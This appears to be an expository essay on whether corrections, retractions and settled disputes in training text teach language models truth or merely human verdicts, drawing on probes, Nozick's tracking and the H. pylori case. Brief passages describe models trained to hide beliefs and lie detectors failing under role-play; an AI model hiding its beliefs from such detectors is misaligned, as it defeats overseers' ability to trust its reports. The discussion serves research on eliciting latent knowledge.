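# Do corrections, retractions and settled disputes in training text push language models towards the truth?

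## How text predictors learn, and the kinds of text that correct other text

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Most of that text comes from the web, books and journals, and some of it was written to say that other text is wrong: letters disputing a study, fact-checks, journal corrections, retraction notices and accounts of how a controversy ended. Training on this *corrective text* might help a model learn which claims are true, or it might teach the model only which sorts of claim people contradict. These lessons differ whenever people contradict something true or leave a falsehood uncontested. To judge which the model is more likely to learn, we need to know what training rewards and what corrective text contains.

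### Next-token prediction and log loss

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, call the first stage of training *pretraining*. In this stage, the model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text, and the training program compares each prediction with the token that actually follows. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer is already in it. Good predictions can require considerable knowledge. Completing "The square root of 4 is" requires arithmetic, and naming the author of *A Room of One's Own* requires knowing a fact about literature.

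The penalty for each forecast is the *log loss*:

loss = −log₂ p(next token)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With a base-2 logarithm, the result is the number of bits that an ideal compressor using the model would need to store that token. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) sets out this equivalence, and the working compressor in *High-Throughput LLM-Based Compression and What It Takes* (2026) uses it.

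Suppose a text reads "Two other laboratories repeated the experiment, and the effect", and the next token is "disappeared". A model's loss on that token is 1 bit if it gave "disappeared" a probability of 1/2, 3 bits if it gave it 1/8, and 10 bits if it gave it 1/1024.

The loss formula has no term for truth, so when a text contains a mistake, the model that best predicts the mistake gets the lowest loss.

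Training lowers the loss by changing the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour. Beam, an open-weight model from the company Reflection, has 501.3 billion of them, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). For each parameter, the *gradient* gives how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that parameter changed slightly. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) describes the loss as the height of a landscape and the gradient as its slope. The training program moves all the parameters a small step downhill, then repeats this with the next batch of text. One document seldom changes the parameters much, but a pattern that recurs across thousands of documents pushes them in the same direction thousands of times.

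*Finetuning* means further training of a pretrained model on a smaller, chosen body of text. In the form that Jurafsky and Martin describe, the loss is the same and only the data change. Finetuning is also much smaller in scale than pretraining. Reflection pretrained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens, then ran "midtraining" stages of 850 billion and 100 billion tokens before a short supervised finetuning phase. Reinforcement learning followed, in which a score for a whole attempt replaces the token-by-token loss. Ordinary corrective text mostly enters during pretraining. Experimenters studying the effect of one particular correction more often add it by finetuning, since few of them can afford to pretrain a large model twice. Developers also select for correctness by filtering training data, which works whether or not the text contains any corrections. For its midtraining data, Reflection had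 machines rewrite source material and checked the results against known answers where it could.

### Why the order of claim and correction matters

Models of this kind predict each token using only the tokens before it. If a page states a claim and then corrects it, the correction comes too late to help the model predict the claim, so the model's loss on the claim is exactly what it would be without the correction. A model can use a warning placed before the claim, such as "The following rumour is false", to lower its loss on the claim, because the warning changes what text is likely to follow.

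Experiments with labels on web pages give some idea of the size of these effects. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on educational web text, with a label before or after each document. With the web address in front, a model trained on 60 billion tokens matched the test performance that ordinary training reached after 100 billion. Fan and colleagues think the address lowers the loss partly because its ending summarises the page. A finely graded quality score in front worked as well as the address, but a coarse score in front brought no noticeable gain. The coarse score did help when it came after the document, as a judgement follows a claim, and the model had to predict it. In that arrangement, the model matched the 100-billion-token result after 80 billion tokens.

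These gains are small, about a percentage point or less on the average of nine tests, and the scores measured educational value, which is very different from truth. Labels also don't always help. In a study of artificial grammars, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), the loss at the tenth token was almost the same without labels in training (0.7244) as with the most detailed ones (0.7248). Developers of large models still use the technique. For example, each text used to train *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) was preceded by its content type, language, domain and source.

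A later correction can still affect how a model processes the claim. When the model predicts a verdict, it uses what it computed earlier, at the claim, and the gradient of the loss on the verdict flows back through those earlier computations. So training can teach a model to compute, while reading a claim, something that is useful only later in the text. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, call this *pre-caching*. To measure it, they trained models with this gradient blocked. On an artificial task designed to require advance computation, the loss was 0.0074 with ordinary training and 1.26 with the gradient blocked, no better than always answering zero. On natural language, blocking the gradient did little harm to the small model GPT-2, but the effect grew with model size and was no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters.

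Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) describe a further route in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*. A transformer, the usual design for a language model, applies the same parameters at every position, so a computation it learns at one position tends to run at others too. A feature that helps the model predict verdicts may therefore be active over any claim, including claims nobody has corrected.

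### The parts of a correction

Corrective text has up to four parts. The *claim* is the statement in question. The *verdict* is the judgement on it, such as refuted, unreliable or upheld. The *grounds* are the reasons for the verdict, and the *replacement* is the claim the writer puts in place of a rejected one.

These parts appear in several kinds of document. In a rebuttal, a critic argues that someone else's claim is wrong. In a fact-check, a journalist tests a claim circulating in public. An erratum or corrigendum formally corrects an article that otherwise stands; many journals use "erratum" for the publisher's mistakes and "corrigendum" for the authors'. A journal issues a retraction notice to withdraw an entire article. In a report of a settled dispute, a writer describes a past disagreement and its outcome.

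Most of the examples below come from three scientific episodes. The first began in April 2024, when researchers at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research published an estimate of the economic damage from climate change in *Nature*. The journal published two critiques in August 2025, and the researchers retracted the paper that December, as reported by Retraction Watch (2025), a news site about corrections in science. The second is a study of flame retardants in black plastic kitchen utensils. Liu, Brandsma and Schreder (2024) corrected an arithmetic error in their study in *Corrigendum to ‘From e-waste to living space’*. RNZ (2024), New Zealand's public broadcaster, explained the error to general readers in a report that serves as a fact-check, though RNZ did not label it one. The third is "arsenic life", a 2010 paper in *Science* about a bacterium that supposedly used arsenic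 where all known life uses phosphorus. Scientific American's *‘Arsenic Life’ Microbe Study Retracted after 15 Years of Controversy* covers its retraction. The retraction notice in the table, *Retraction: Endometriosis and pregnancy* (2025), is from the journal *PLOS One* and is unrelated to these episodes.

| Kind and example | Claim | Verdict | Grounds | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttal: first critique of the climate paper, via Retraction Watch | World output will be 62% lower by 2100 | Too high | Anomalies in the data for Uzbekistan; result about three times earlier estimates | Without Uzbekistan, a figure close to earlier ones |
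| Fact-check: RNZ | Exposure from utensils comes close to the official danger level | Overestimated tenfold | A multiplication error | Exposure only a tenth as close to that level |
| Corrigendum: Liu and colleagues | The reference dose for a 60 kg adult is 42,000 nanograms a day | Wrong | Miscalculation from 7,000 nanograms per kilogram | 420,000 nanograms a day |
| Retraction notice: *Retraction* in *PLOS One* | Absent | Retracted | Concerns about compromised peer review | Absent |
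| Report of a settled dispute: Scientific American | A microbe can live on arsenic in place of phosphorus | Retracted | Contaminated samples; two later studies | The microbe merely stores arsenic very well |

Rebuttals usually give strong grounds for rejecting a claim but little to replace it, because a critic only has to show that something went wrong. In the second critique of the climate paper, Christof Schötz argued that the paper had understated its uncertainty, and that its results were not statistically significant once this was corrected. He removed a number without supplying another. The verdict in a rebuttal is also one party's opinion, and it can be mixed. Elango's *Letter to the editor of Heliyon*, for example, reports an error in a growth-rate calculation but concludes that the study's results still stand.

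Fact-checkers write for people who have not read the original, so they normally restate the claim and give a verdict with reasons. Here too, the part most often missing is the correct claim that should replace the false one, as when the verdict is only "There is no evidence for this."

Corrigenda tend to be the most complete. *Correction to: The QALY is ableist* (Schneider, 2024) gives the wrong sentence, the right one, the reason for the change (the sentence had £19,000, but the equation after it uses £38,000) and the name of the reader who noticed the error. But some corrigenda leave out both the old and the new values. For example, *Errors in Abstract, Results, and Table* (2026), a notice in *JAMA Network Open*, says a coding error produced odds ratios that were much too low.

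Even a complete correction can contain errors. In their first corrigendum, Liu and colleagues compared the corrected dose with an estimated intake of 34,700 nanograms a day, a figure they kept from the original paper. A second, *Corrigendum to ‘From e-waste to living space’* (Liu, Brandsma and Schreder, September 2025), cut that intake to 7,900 nanograms because they had misapplied a formula. The first corrigendum therefore gave the right dose and the wrong intake in the same paragraph, and the log loss rewarded a model trained on it for predicting both.

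Retraction notices leave out the most. They commonly give the claim only as an article title, offer no replacement for it, and cite procedural reasons. In *RETRACTION: Garden Landscape Design Method in Public Health Urban Planning* (2025), the publisher Wiley lists six signs of manipulation, states that it found "one or more" of them, and calls the content "unreliable", which is weaker than calling it false. The opening word "RETRACTION" also leaves little to predict about the verdict, so most of the remaining loss comes from predicting which article was retracted and how the reasons are worded.

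It can also be hard to tell from a retraction how large the error was. Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) explains that *Nature* judged the changes to the climate paper too large for a correction. Yet the authors' revised estimate of lost income after 26 years was 17%, with a wider range of uncertainty, compared with 19% in the original. Schötz replied that the revision had not resolved his objections.

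Reports of settled disputes often contain all four parts in brief, but they usually lack the detailed evidence and sometimes omit the losing side's case. Retraction Watch's *After 15 years of controversy, Science retracts ‘arsenic life’ paper* (2025) is fuller than most. *Science* had published eight technical comments on the paper, and two papers from 2012 described failed attempts to replicate it. The editors gave contamination as a reason in a blog post but left it out of the retraction notice. The retraction did not end the disagreement. Most of the paper's authors signed a letter objecting to it, and one of them said they had answered the contamination argument in 2011.

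### Same document or separate document

Whether a model can directly connect a claim with its correction depends on where each appears. One American television station put its update on the kitchenware story above the unchanged old report, under the headline *Study finds flame retardants in food contacting utensils* (2024). A model processes the update on that page first and can use it when predicting the uncorrected text that follows. A corrigendum that quotes the mistake, as the first one by Liu and colleagues does, also puts the claim and correction in the same document, even though the original article is elsewhere.

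Most rebuttals and retraction notices are separate documents from the work they correct. Training programs pack many documents into one long sequence, and in Beam's case each token has access only to tokens from its own document. When such a model predicts the text of a retraction notice, the only parts of the retracted paper it can use are those the notice repeats. Anything else must come from its parameters, as set by earlier training. Some developers allow access across document boundaries, which *Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026) describes as standard, but random packing will rarely put a paper and its retraction together.

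Even when an error and its correction belong to the same document, they may not appear together in training. In Beam's pretraining, Reflection cut long documents into pieces of about 16,000 tokens and shuffled them, so a correction at the end of a book could end up far from the chapter it corrects. When a journal repairs an article in place, as *JAMA Network Open* did with the odds ratios, a later copy of the article contains the new values and no record of the dispute.

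### Why the question is asked

People want to use models for questions whose answers they cannot check. Getting a model to report what it knows in such cases is called *eliciting latent knowledge*. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of an AI that answers questions about the weather. Its developers cannot observe whether the sun was shining, so their feedback cannot directly reward a correct answer about sunshine. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) uses a distinction that Paul Christiano and colleagues drew in 2021 between a "direct translator", which reports what the model internally represents, and a "human simulator", which reports what a human judge would conclude from limited evidence. The gap between model and judge can already be measured on some tasks. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), a method that needs no human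 labels reached 80% accuracy on a task where people managed about 60%. Corrective text is a large written record of human judges reaching conclusions. If a model learns only to predict those conclusions from it, then reading out the model's "knowledge" will return the human verdict, including on questions where the humans are wrong.

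## Three things a model could track: the truth, the verdict, and the look of a doubtful claim

When people dispute a claim, a language model's answer about it might depend on any of three things. The first is whether the claim is true (T). The second is the verdict people have reached on it (V), such as accepted, refuted or retracted. The third is the claim's *contradiction cues* (C), meaning features of its wording, topic or source that predict that someone will contradict it, whether or not it is true. An advertisement for a miracle cure has many of these cues, while a dose in a toxicology table has almost none.

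The verdict that matters for training is the one that particular people reached at a particular date, with the evidence they had, and then wrote down. If V meant the verdict that perfectly informed people would reach after unlimited inquiry, it would hardly ever differ from T. A model that tracks V resembles the "human simulator" of the previous section. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes a natural but undesirable way for a trained system to generalise, which is to give the answers that humans would judge to be true.

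### What it means to track something

The philosopher Robert Nozick gave an account of tracking in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). An anthology edited by Jonathan Dancy contains an abridged version, *Knowledge and Scepticism* (1988). He wanted to know what a person needs, besides a true belief, in order to have knowledge. He proposed two conditions on a person S and a claim p:

- If p were not true, S would not believe that p.
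- If p were true, S would believe that p.

Philosophers call the first condition *sensitivity* and the second *adherence*. A true belief that meets both conditions "tracks the truth", in Nozick's phrase. In *The resilience of sensitivity*, Becker and Black find earlier versions of sensitivity in work by Fred Dretske (1971) and Alvin Goldman (1976).

Nozick meant adherence to cover situations slightly different from the actual one, so it adds a requirement even when p is true and S believes it. He illustrated it with a case from Gilbert Harman. Newspapers report that a dictator has been killed, and then all the country's media falsely deny it. One person misses the denials and goes on believing the truth. She meets the sensitivity condition but not adherence, because she would have believed the denials if she had seen them. Some later philosophers reject adherence as a requirement for knowledge,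 but it is still useful for defining tracking.

We can apply these conditions to a text predictor by replacing "believes that p" with something measurable, such as giving the answer "true" a probability above one half when asked about p. As in Harman's case, a model might give the right answer only because its training text happened to leave out the false denials of p. It would have been wrong if trained on a slightly different sample of documents, so it fails adherence.

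Sensitivity is harder to apply, because a pretrained model learns about the facts only through text. If the facts had been different but every document had stayed the same, the same training run would have produced the same model. A model can therefore be sensitive to a fact only if the fact affects what people write. For most claims, the verdict depends on the truth, so a model can track the truth by tracking the verdict. If Lyon were the capital of France, people would say so in print, and a model that merely repeated the accepted view would answer "Lyon".

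Tracking the truth differs from tracking the verdict when people would have reached the same verdict whether or not the claim was true. To track the truth in such cases, a model needs some other link between the fact and the text, such as a published measurement, a calculation it can redo, or an observation that does not fit the accepted view. Its answer would have to change with that evidence even if the verdict did not. A model that tracks the look of a doubtful claim changes its answer when someone rewords the claim or moves it to a less respectable source, even though the truth and the verdict stay the same.

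### Where the three give different answers

The table shows how three idealised predictors would answer when asked whether each claim is true. Each predictor tracks one of the three variables perfectly.

| Claim | Truth-tracker | Verdict-tracker | Cue-tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | True | True | True |
| The Earth is flat | False | False | False |
| The reference dose for a 60 kg adult is 42,000 nanograms a day (before the correction) | False | True | True |
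| Antibiotics can cure stomach ulcers (today) | True | True | False |
| Spiral bacteria live in the human stomach (in 1960) | True | False | False |
| A sound result in a paper retracted for plagiarism | True | False | True |
| Daily intake from kitchen utensils is 34,700 nanograms (in early 2025) | False | True | True |

A test made of claims like the first two cannot distinguish the predictors. Truth and verdict by definition agree on every correctly judged claim. The cue-tracker gives the same answers if the false claims look doubtful, as they will when the test writer picks well-known myths.

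The reference dose in the black plastic study was false but soberly worded. Until someone noticed the multiplication error, there was no verdict against the figure, so a model could have caught the mistake only by redoing the multiplication. Other sober falsehoods were once the accepted view. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) uses the example "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", which Charles Darwin's contemporaries would have endorsed. Physicists have since rejected the aether, so a model that tracks verdicts and was trained on modern text would classify the claim as false. A model that tracks the look of a doubtful claim could still mistake it for true, because it reads like a textbook.

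The claim "Antibiotics can cure stomach ulcers" has the opposite problem. It is true, and specialists now accept it, but it resembles a health rumour because it involves a common chronic illness, a cheap pill and a story about doctors who wouldn't listen.

Suppose a journal retracts a paper because its authors copied their text from another group, and nobody doubts the results. The retraction is a verdict on the article and has no bearing on whether its claims are true. A model that treats every retracted claim as false will get sound results like these wrong. It could make this mistake often, because many retraction notices give procedural reasons.

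The intake figure appeared in the first corrigendum to the same study, which was itself corrected in September 2025. A model with a *cutoff* (the date after which no text enters its training data) in early 2025 would have been trained on the wrong figure in the study's own formal correction. For a model that tracks the verdict, such a correction would normally be a reliable source.

### A true claim that specialists rejected

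The row about stomach bacteria comes from the history of *Helicobacter pylori*, the bacterium now known to cause many ulcers. *Helicobacter pylori* (2001), a reference book edited by Mobley, Mendz and Hazell, dates the first well-known sighting of such bacteria to 1893, when an anatomist in Turin described them in the stomachs of dogs. *Unidentified Curved Bacilli on Gastric Epithelium in Active Chronic Gastritis* (Warren and Marshall, 1983), a pair of letters to *The Lancet*, cites two later reports in humans. Doenges found spiral organisms in 43% of 242 stomachs examined after death, and Freedberg and Barron found them in 37% of 35 stomachs that surgeons had partly removed.

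In 1954 Palmer published what looked like a decisive rebuttal, having examined 1,140 biopsy specimens and found no such organism. He concluded that the bacteria came from the mouth and multiplied only after death or close to ulcers. His sample was much larger than those of the studies he was correcting, but he was wrong. Marshall attributed the error to Palmer's not having used silver stains. Warren had found the bacteria hard to see with the ordinary stain and easy to see with silver. The paper *Helicobacter pylori* calls the missing stain a guess and adds that no one knows how Palmer overlooked an organism that more than half the population must have carried.

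Researchers paid the bacteria little attention for decades afterwards. In 1975 Steer and Colin-Jones saw bacteria in 80% of patients with gastric ulcers, but identified them as *Pseudomonas*, possibly a contaminant. Warren recalls in *Reminiscences on Helicobacter pylori* that when he began finding the organism in Perth, it was a "known fact" that bacteria could not grow in the stomach. The people making the claim could also put specialists off. Walter Peterson, a gastroenterologist who had been sceptical, told Good Morning America that Marshall "came across as a zealot".

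In a 1984 study of 100 patients, Marshall and Warren found the bacteria in all 13 people with duodenal ulcers. This was only an association, but later trials found that getting rid of the bacteria cured ulcers. In 1994 a US National Institutes of Health expert panel recommended treating such ulcers with antibiotics. Marshall and Warren shared a Nobel Prize in 2005.

A verdict-tracking model trained on the medical literature up to 1960 would have given the wrong answer about stomach bacteria. It would also have failed Nozick's sensitivity condition, because Palmer's method would have found nothing whether or not the bacteria were there, so a model repeating his conclusion would have given the same answer either way.

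A model using only the text available in 1960 might not have done better. Readers could tell from the published counts that somebody's method or interpretation was at fault, because 1,140 biopsies could not all have missed the organism by chance if even a third of people carried it. But they could not tell whose from the counts alone. Many of Doenges's specimens had decayed too far to be useful for diagnosis, and contamination was a reasonable explanation for what he saw, so a careful reader might well have sided with Palmer. To track the truth, a model must therefore do more than weigh the available text well. The text must also contain evidence that would have been different if the claim had been false, and enough of it to outweigh the misleading evidence.

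### What would count as a model believing a claim

The definitions so far concern a model's answers. Researchers also look inside models for something that plays the role of belief. They usually use a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict from a model's internal activations whether the statement the model has just processed is true. A probe learns from labelled examples, so it may learn to detect anything that correlates with truth in those examples.

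Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested this by negating statements. They trained probes on the activations of LLaMA 30b, a model from Meta, using statements about animals, cities, companies and other topics. The probes were right 81–83% of the time on scientific facts, a topic left out of training. When they negated those facts, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37–41%, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and negated statements about companies to the training set raised accuracy on the negated facts only to 53–60%.

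More varied training data might fix the trouble with negation. The overlap between truth and accepted opinion is much harder to fix, because people can only label claims whose truth they think they know. Levinstein and Herrmann list properties that a probe could detect instead of truth and still score well. These include "true and commonly believed" and "accepted by the scientific community", which is the same property as V.

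Probes that need no labels have a version of the same problem. One method, Contrast-Consistent Search, trains a probe on pairs made up of a statement and its negation. If p₊ and p₋ are the probe's scores for the two, training minimises the average over all pairs of

(1 − p₊ − p₋)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term penalises scores that do not add up to 1, and the second penalises scores near 0.5. A probe that reported the medical consensus of 1960 would give 0 to "spiral bacteria live in the human stomach" and 1 to the negation. Both terms would be zero, so the probe would get a perfect score with two wrong answers. In Levinstein and Herrmann's tests, probes of this kind reached a very low loss with an accuracy of only 50–57%, mostly by detecting which sentence contained the negation. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) similarly argues that other people's beliefs satisfy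 the same consistency conditions as knowledge. In its experiments, probes trained without labels reported the opinion of a character the model was simulating, though that result may have other explanations.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for calling an internal representation belief-like. A representation can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

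- *Accuracy*: what we read out should be mostly right on questions where we expect the model to know the answer.
- *Coherence*: it should be roughly consistent across negations, combinations and rephrasings. A model that represents "Paris is in France" as true should represent "Paris is not in France" as false.
- *Uniformity*: the same method of reading it out should work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
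- *Use*: the model should rely on the representation when it produces text. If researchers push "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false inside the model, its advice for a rainy day should get worse.

*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) applied these criteria to several models. Large models did well on accuracy and use and moderately on coherence, and probes trained on diverse data found directions that worked across subjects. This is good evidence that the models contain something like beliefs. But a representation of expert opinion could also meet all four criteria, since expert opinion is mostly accurate on settled questions, fairly coherent, available on many subjects and very useful for predicting text. The use criterion comes closest to separating truth from opinion. Representing the truth about stomach bacteria would better help a model predict the result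 of a new silver stain, while representing the consensus of 1960 would better help it predict a textbook from that year. But researchers can see this difference only by testing claims on which experts were wrong.

A study by Sturgeon and colleagues offers a partial test, because it sorts statements both by whether they are true today and by whether people in a past era accepted them. They finetuned Llama 3.3 70B to speak as various historical figures, then used a probe to score its internal activity on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. The model took on the characters' identities in 98% of tests, yet the scores for falsehoods those characters would have believed rose by only 0.05. So the probe was picking up something more stable than what the model said in character. That could still have been the modern verdict rather than the truth, because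 the study's labels for truth today are the modern consensus.

Other probes have proved less stable under role-play. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models answer questions as characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as conspiracy theorists, and collected 8,916 responses. Many of the eight probes did not reliably flag the falsehoods. They took their readings from the model's own answers, whereas Sturgeon and colleagues took theirs from statements given to the model. Von Klinski and colleagues call for training data that separates truth from confounding concepts. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested four lie detectors on models trained to hide beliefs that researchers had verified in the models' written reasoning, and concluded that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

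### The objection that a model only predicts words

The main objection to saying that a language model has beliefs is that it only predicts sequences. Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare language model just captures which words are likely to follow which others, so its internal workings cannot be sensitive to whether those words are true. Emily Bender and colleagues made a similar argument in 2021, calling such a model a "stochastic parrot".

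Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means. An investor may care only about profit, but she still needs beliefs about how companies will perform. Similarly, a model trained only to predict words might represent what is true because doing so improves its predictions. Levinstein and Herrmann treat whether this happens as a largely empirical question, because some environments reward accurate beliefs and others don't.

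The reply answers the claim that a word predictor cannot have beliefs, but the comparison with the investor has a limit. Her profits depend on how the companies perform, while a model's loss depends on what people wrote. A belief about the writers' opinions can lower that loss as much as a belief about the world, or more.

Whatever a model has may also be too unstable to call belief. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes model beliefs as far more dependent on context than those of people or animals, since a few words in the prompt can change them or start the model role-playing. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise finds little exact probabilistic coherence in models, but still treats approximate coherence as useful.

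Recent evidence suggests that capable models are more consistent than this worry implies, at least on some tasks. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models about the same cases in 16 ways, including requests for probabilities, yes-or-no decisions and bets. The cases involved screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, from some of its answers about a case and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, these predictions put cases in the right order about 80–95% of the time. Smolin and Wilder conclude that belief is a useful idea for predicting what such models will do. But the number would predict a model's answers about a patient equally well if it stood for the chance that a doctor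 would diagnose kidney disease rather than the chance that the patient has it.

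## The argument that corrective text rewards knowing the truth

What a fact-checker writes about a claim depends partly on what she found when she looked into it. A model that already knows whether the claim is true should therefore predict her verdict better, and so have a lower log loss. The argument needs five premises:

1. Training text contains verdicts.
2. Those verdicts agree with the truth more often than chance would bring about.
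3. A model can work out from other text whether a claim is true.
4. Working out the truth lowers the log loss more than contradiction cues or memorised verdicts do.
5. Training finds whatever lowers the loss.

If all five hold, predicting corrective text pushes a model towards tracking the truth. Critics mostly accept that verdicts exist and are often right, but they doubt that a model can learn the truth from text alone, or that it needs to.

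### Verdicts and how often they are right

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that pretraining has no "true/false" labels on its statements. Corrective text is an exception, since "refuted" is in effect a label, but it covers only a few of the claims in the training data. The reward for knowing the truth is therefore small, but it still exists. A model can learn its facts from unlabelled text, and it needs the labelled claims only so that telling true from false lowers its loss.

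Verdicts can agree with the truth more often than chance without rewarding a model for knowing the truth. Suppose 80% of checked claims are false and a fact-checker refutes every claim. She is right 80% of the time, but knowing which claims are false doesn't help a model predict her verdicts, because they are all the same. The argument requires that people refute false claims more often than they refute true claims that look the same. Knowing the truth would also lower the log loss if this link were reversed. If verdicts were wrong 95% of the time, knowing the truth would save a model exactly as many bits as if they were right 95% of the time, because the model would learn to expect "refuted" after true claims.

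The link between verdicts and the truth is weak in retraction notices that cite only procedural reasons, and it can fail when experts share a mistake, as they did about stomach bacteria after 1954. But many verdicts rest on something anyone can check again, such as a multiplication, a date or the wording of a law. These verdicts are enough to create a link on average, which is all the premise requires, even though a sceptic can object that nobody knows how often verdicts are right, because the only check on a verdict is another verdict. These verdicts don't ensure that a model which tracks the truth on easy questions will also do so on hard ones, where verdicts are less reliable.

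### Working out the truth from text

Text records much more than opinions. *Quick thoughts on language models*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of gravity. People write about things falling when someone lets go of them, about dropping things on the Moon, and about Newtonian mechanics and general relativity. A model that predicts all of this could form a general account of gravity and apply it to a claim that nobody has checked. Text about some facts may also allow an educated guess about others. For this reason, *From Data to Knowledge* (2025), a study of models trained on about five billion tokens of Wikipedia, warns against judging what a model has learned by how often it encountered each fact. Some claims can be checked with hardly any outside evidence. For example, anyone who can multiply 7,000 by 60 can find the error in the black plastic study.

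*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) denies that this amounts to access to the truth. It argues that models depend on samples of text that humans control and cannot evaluate evidence as a form of ground truth, so a model trained on badly reasoned work will reproduce its errors. Models do depend on such samples, and, as with tracking, a fact can influence a model only if it influences what people write. But a historian also works mostly from documents that other people chose to keep, and can still notice when the documents contradict each other. The paper cites persistent hallucinations as evidence that models cannot evaluate evidence, but hallucinations support only the weaker conclusion that models are unreliable.

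A more damaging objection comes from an experiment in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026). Krestnikov trained small models on mathematics problems that each appeared with one correct and one incorrect solution. He then measured the correct solution's share of the total probability the models gave to it and to every error his program could have generated. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50%. When the errors were random, the largest model in this comparison, with 86 million parameters, scored 59.0%. When the errors all followed one false rule, models of every size scored between 43.5% and 48.8%, so they showed no preference for the truth.

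Defenders can reply that only the correct solutions in those training sets conflicted with the false rule, and that none of the text identified the wrong solutions. Real falsehoods usually conflict with something else. A false theory of gravity, for example, would conflict with engineering manuals, satellite data and accounts of falling objects. Corrective text adds a further difference between the false rule and the true one if people refute the false rule more often. But this reply doesn't cover a coherent falsehood that the judges also believe and that conflicts with little in print.

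### What the truth is worth in bits

Suppose that truth, cues and verdicts are all linked. How much does a model gain from knowing the truth when it can already see the cues? Write V for the verdict, T for whether the claim is true, and C for the contradiction cues. A model that knows only C does best by giving each verdict the probability it actually has among claims with those cues. Its average loss is then the *conditional entropy* H(V|C), which measures the uncertainty about V that remains once C is known. If the model also knows T, its lowest possible average loss is H(V|C,T). The gain is the difference between them:

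I(V;T|C) = H(V|C) − H(V|C,T)

Information theorists call this the *conditional mutual information*. It is never negative, because a model can ignore information that doesn't help. *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information* (Jiao, Courtade and colleagues, 2014) starts from the requirement that reprocessing the thing being predicted should never increase the measured benefit of extra information. It shows that, for outcomes with at least three possible values, conditional mutual information is the only measure that meets this requirement, apart from a change of units. With only two values, such as "refuted" and "upheld", other measures also meet it, but the formula still applies to language models because they are trained on log loss.

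Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose that 80% of checked claims are false and that verdicts are right 95% of the time, for true and false claims alike. The chance that a claim is refuted is then 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.77. For a two-way verdict in which "refuted" has probability p, the entropy is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

so a model that knows neither the cues nor the truth pays H(0.77) = 0.778 bits per verdict.

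A cue could also split the claims into two equal halves, one that looks doubtful and one that looks sober. In the doubtful half, 95% of claims are false and the chance of "refuted" is 0.905. In the sober half, 65% are false and the chance is 0.635. The average loss is then 0.700 bits, only about 0.08 less than without the cue. A model that predicts from whether each claim is true gives the right verdict a probability of 0.95, and the cue doesn't improve its predictions.

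| What the model knows | Probability of "refuted" | Average cost in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Neither cue nor truth | 0.77 | 0.778 |
| Cue | 0.905 or 0.635 | 0.700 |
| Cue and truth | 0.95 or 0.05 | 0.286 |

Knowing the truth therefore saves a further 0.41 bits per verdict, about five times what the cue saved. The saving is 0.66 bits for sober claims but only 0.17 for doubtful ones, where the cue already makes the verdict largely predictable. With different numbers, the cue could save more than knowing the truth does, and real base rates depend on which claims fact-checkers choose to check.

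The example also assumes that the model knows the truth perfectly. If the model's guess is right only three times in four, and its errors are unrelated to the cue or the verdict, the saving falls from 0.41 bits to 0.08. A model that is just starting to work out which claims are true therefore gets little reward for it, and may rely on an easily learned cue early in training even if it would later rely on the truth.

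A model that knows the truth still has an average loss of 0.286 bits when it predicts the judge's verdict. The judge is right 19 times in 20, and the model's loss is then only 0.07 bits. When the judge is wrong the loss is 4.3 bits, and these cases account for three-quarters of the average. A model that knew what the judge believed would have no loss. *On Experiments* (2025), a set of derivations in decision theory, includes the standard result that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. So an estimate of the truth cannot predict a verdict better than the truth itself does if the estimate is connected to the verdict only through the truth. An estimate that shares the judge's mistakes does not meet that condition and can do better. In the 1950s, a model that shared Palmer's mistake would have predicted his verdict more accurately than one that knew the bacteria were there.

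So knowing the truth lowers the log loss, but knowing the verdict lowers it more. A defender of the argument can answer that a model has no direct access to the verdict on a new claim. It has to predict what a competent person would conclude, and a good way to do that is to work out the right answer and then allow for human error. On this view, a model that simulates a judge well does so partly by tracking the truth, at least where judges are usually right.

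### Dilution, and headlines that give the verdict away

A saving of 0.41 bits is small relative to the loss over a whole document. Over 1,000 tokens, it averages about 0.0004 bits per token. If the loss averages 3 bits per token, another invented figure, knowing the truth reduces the total by about 0.014%.

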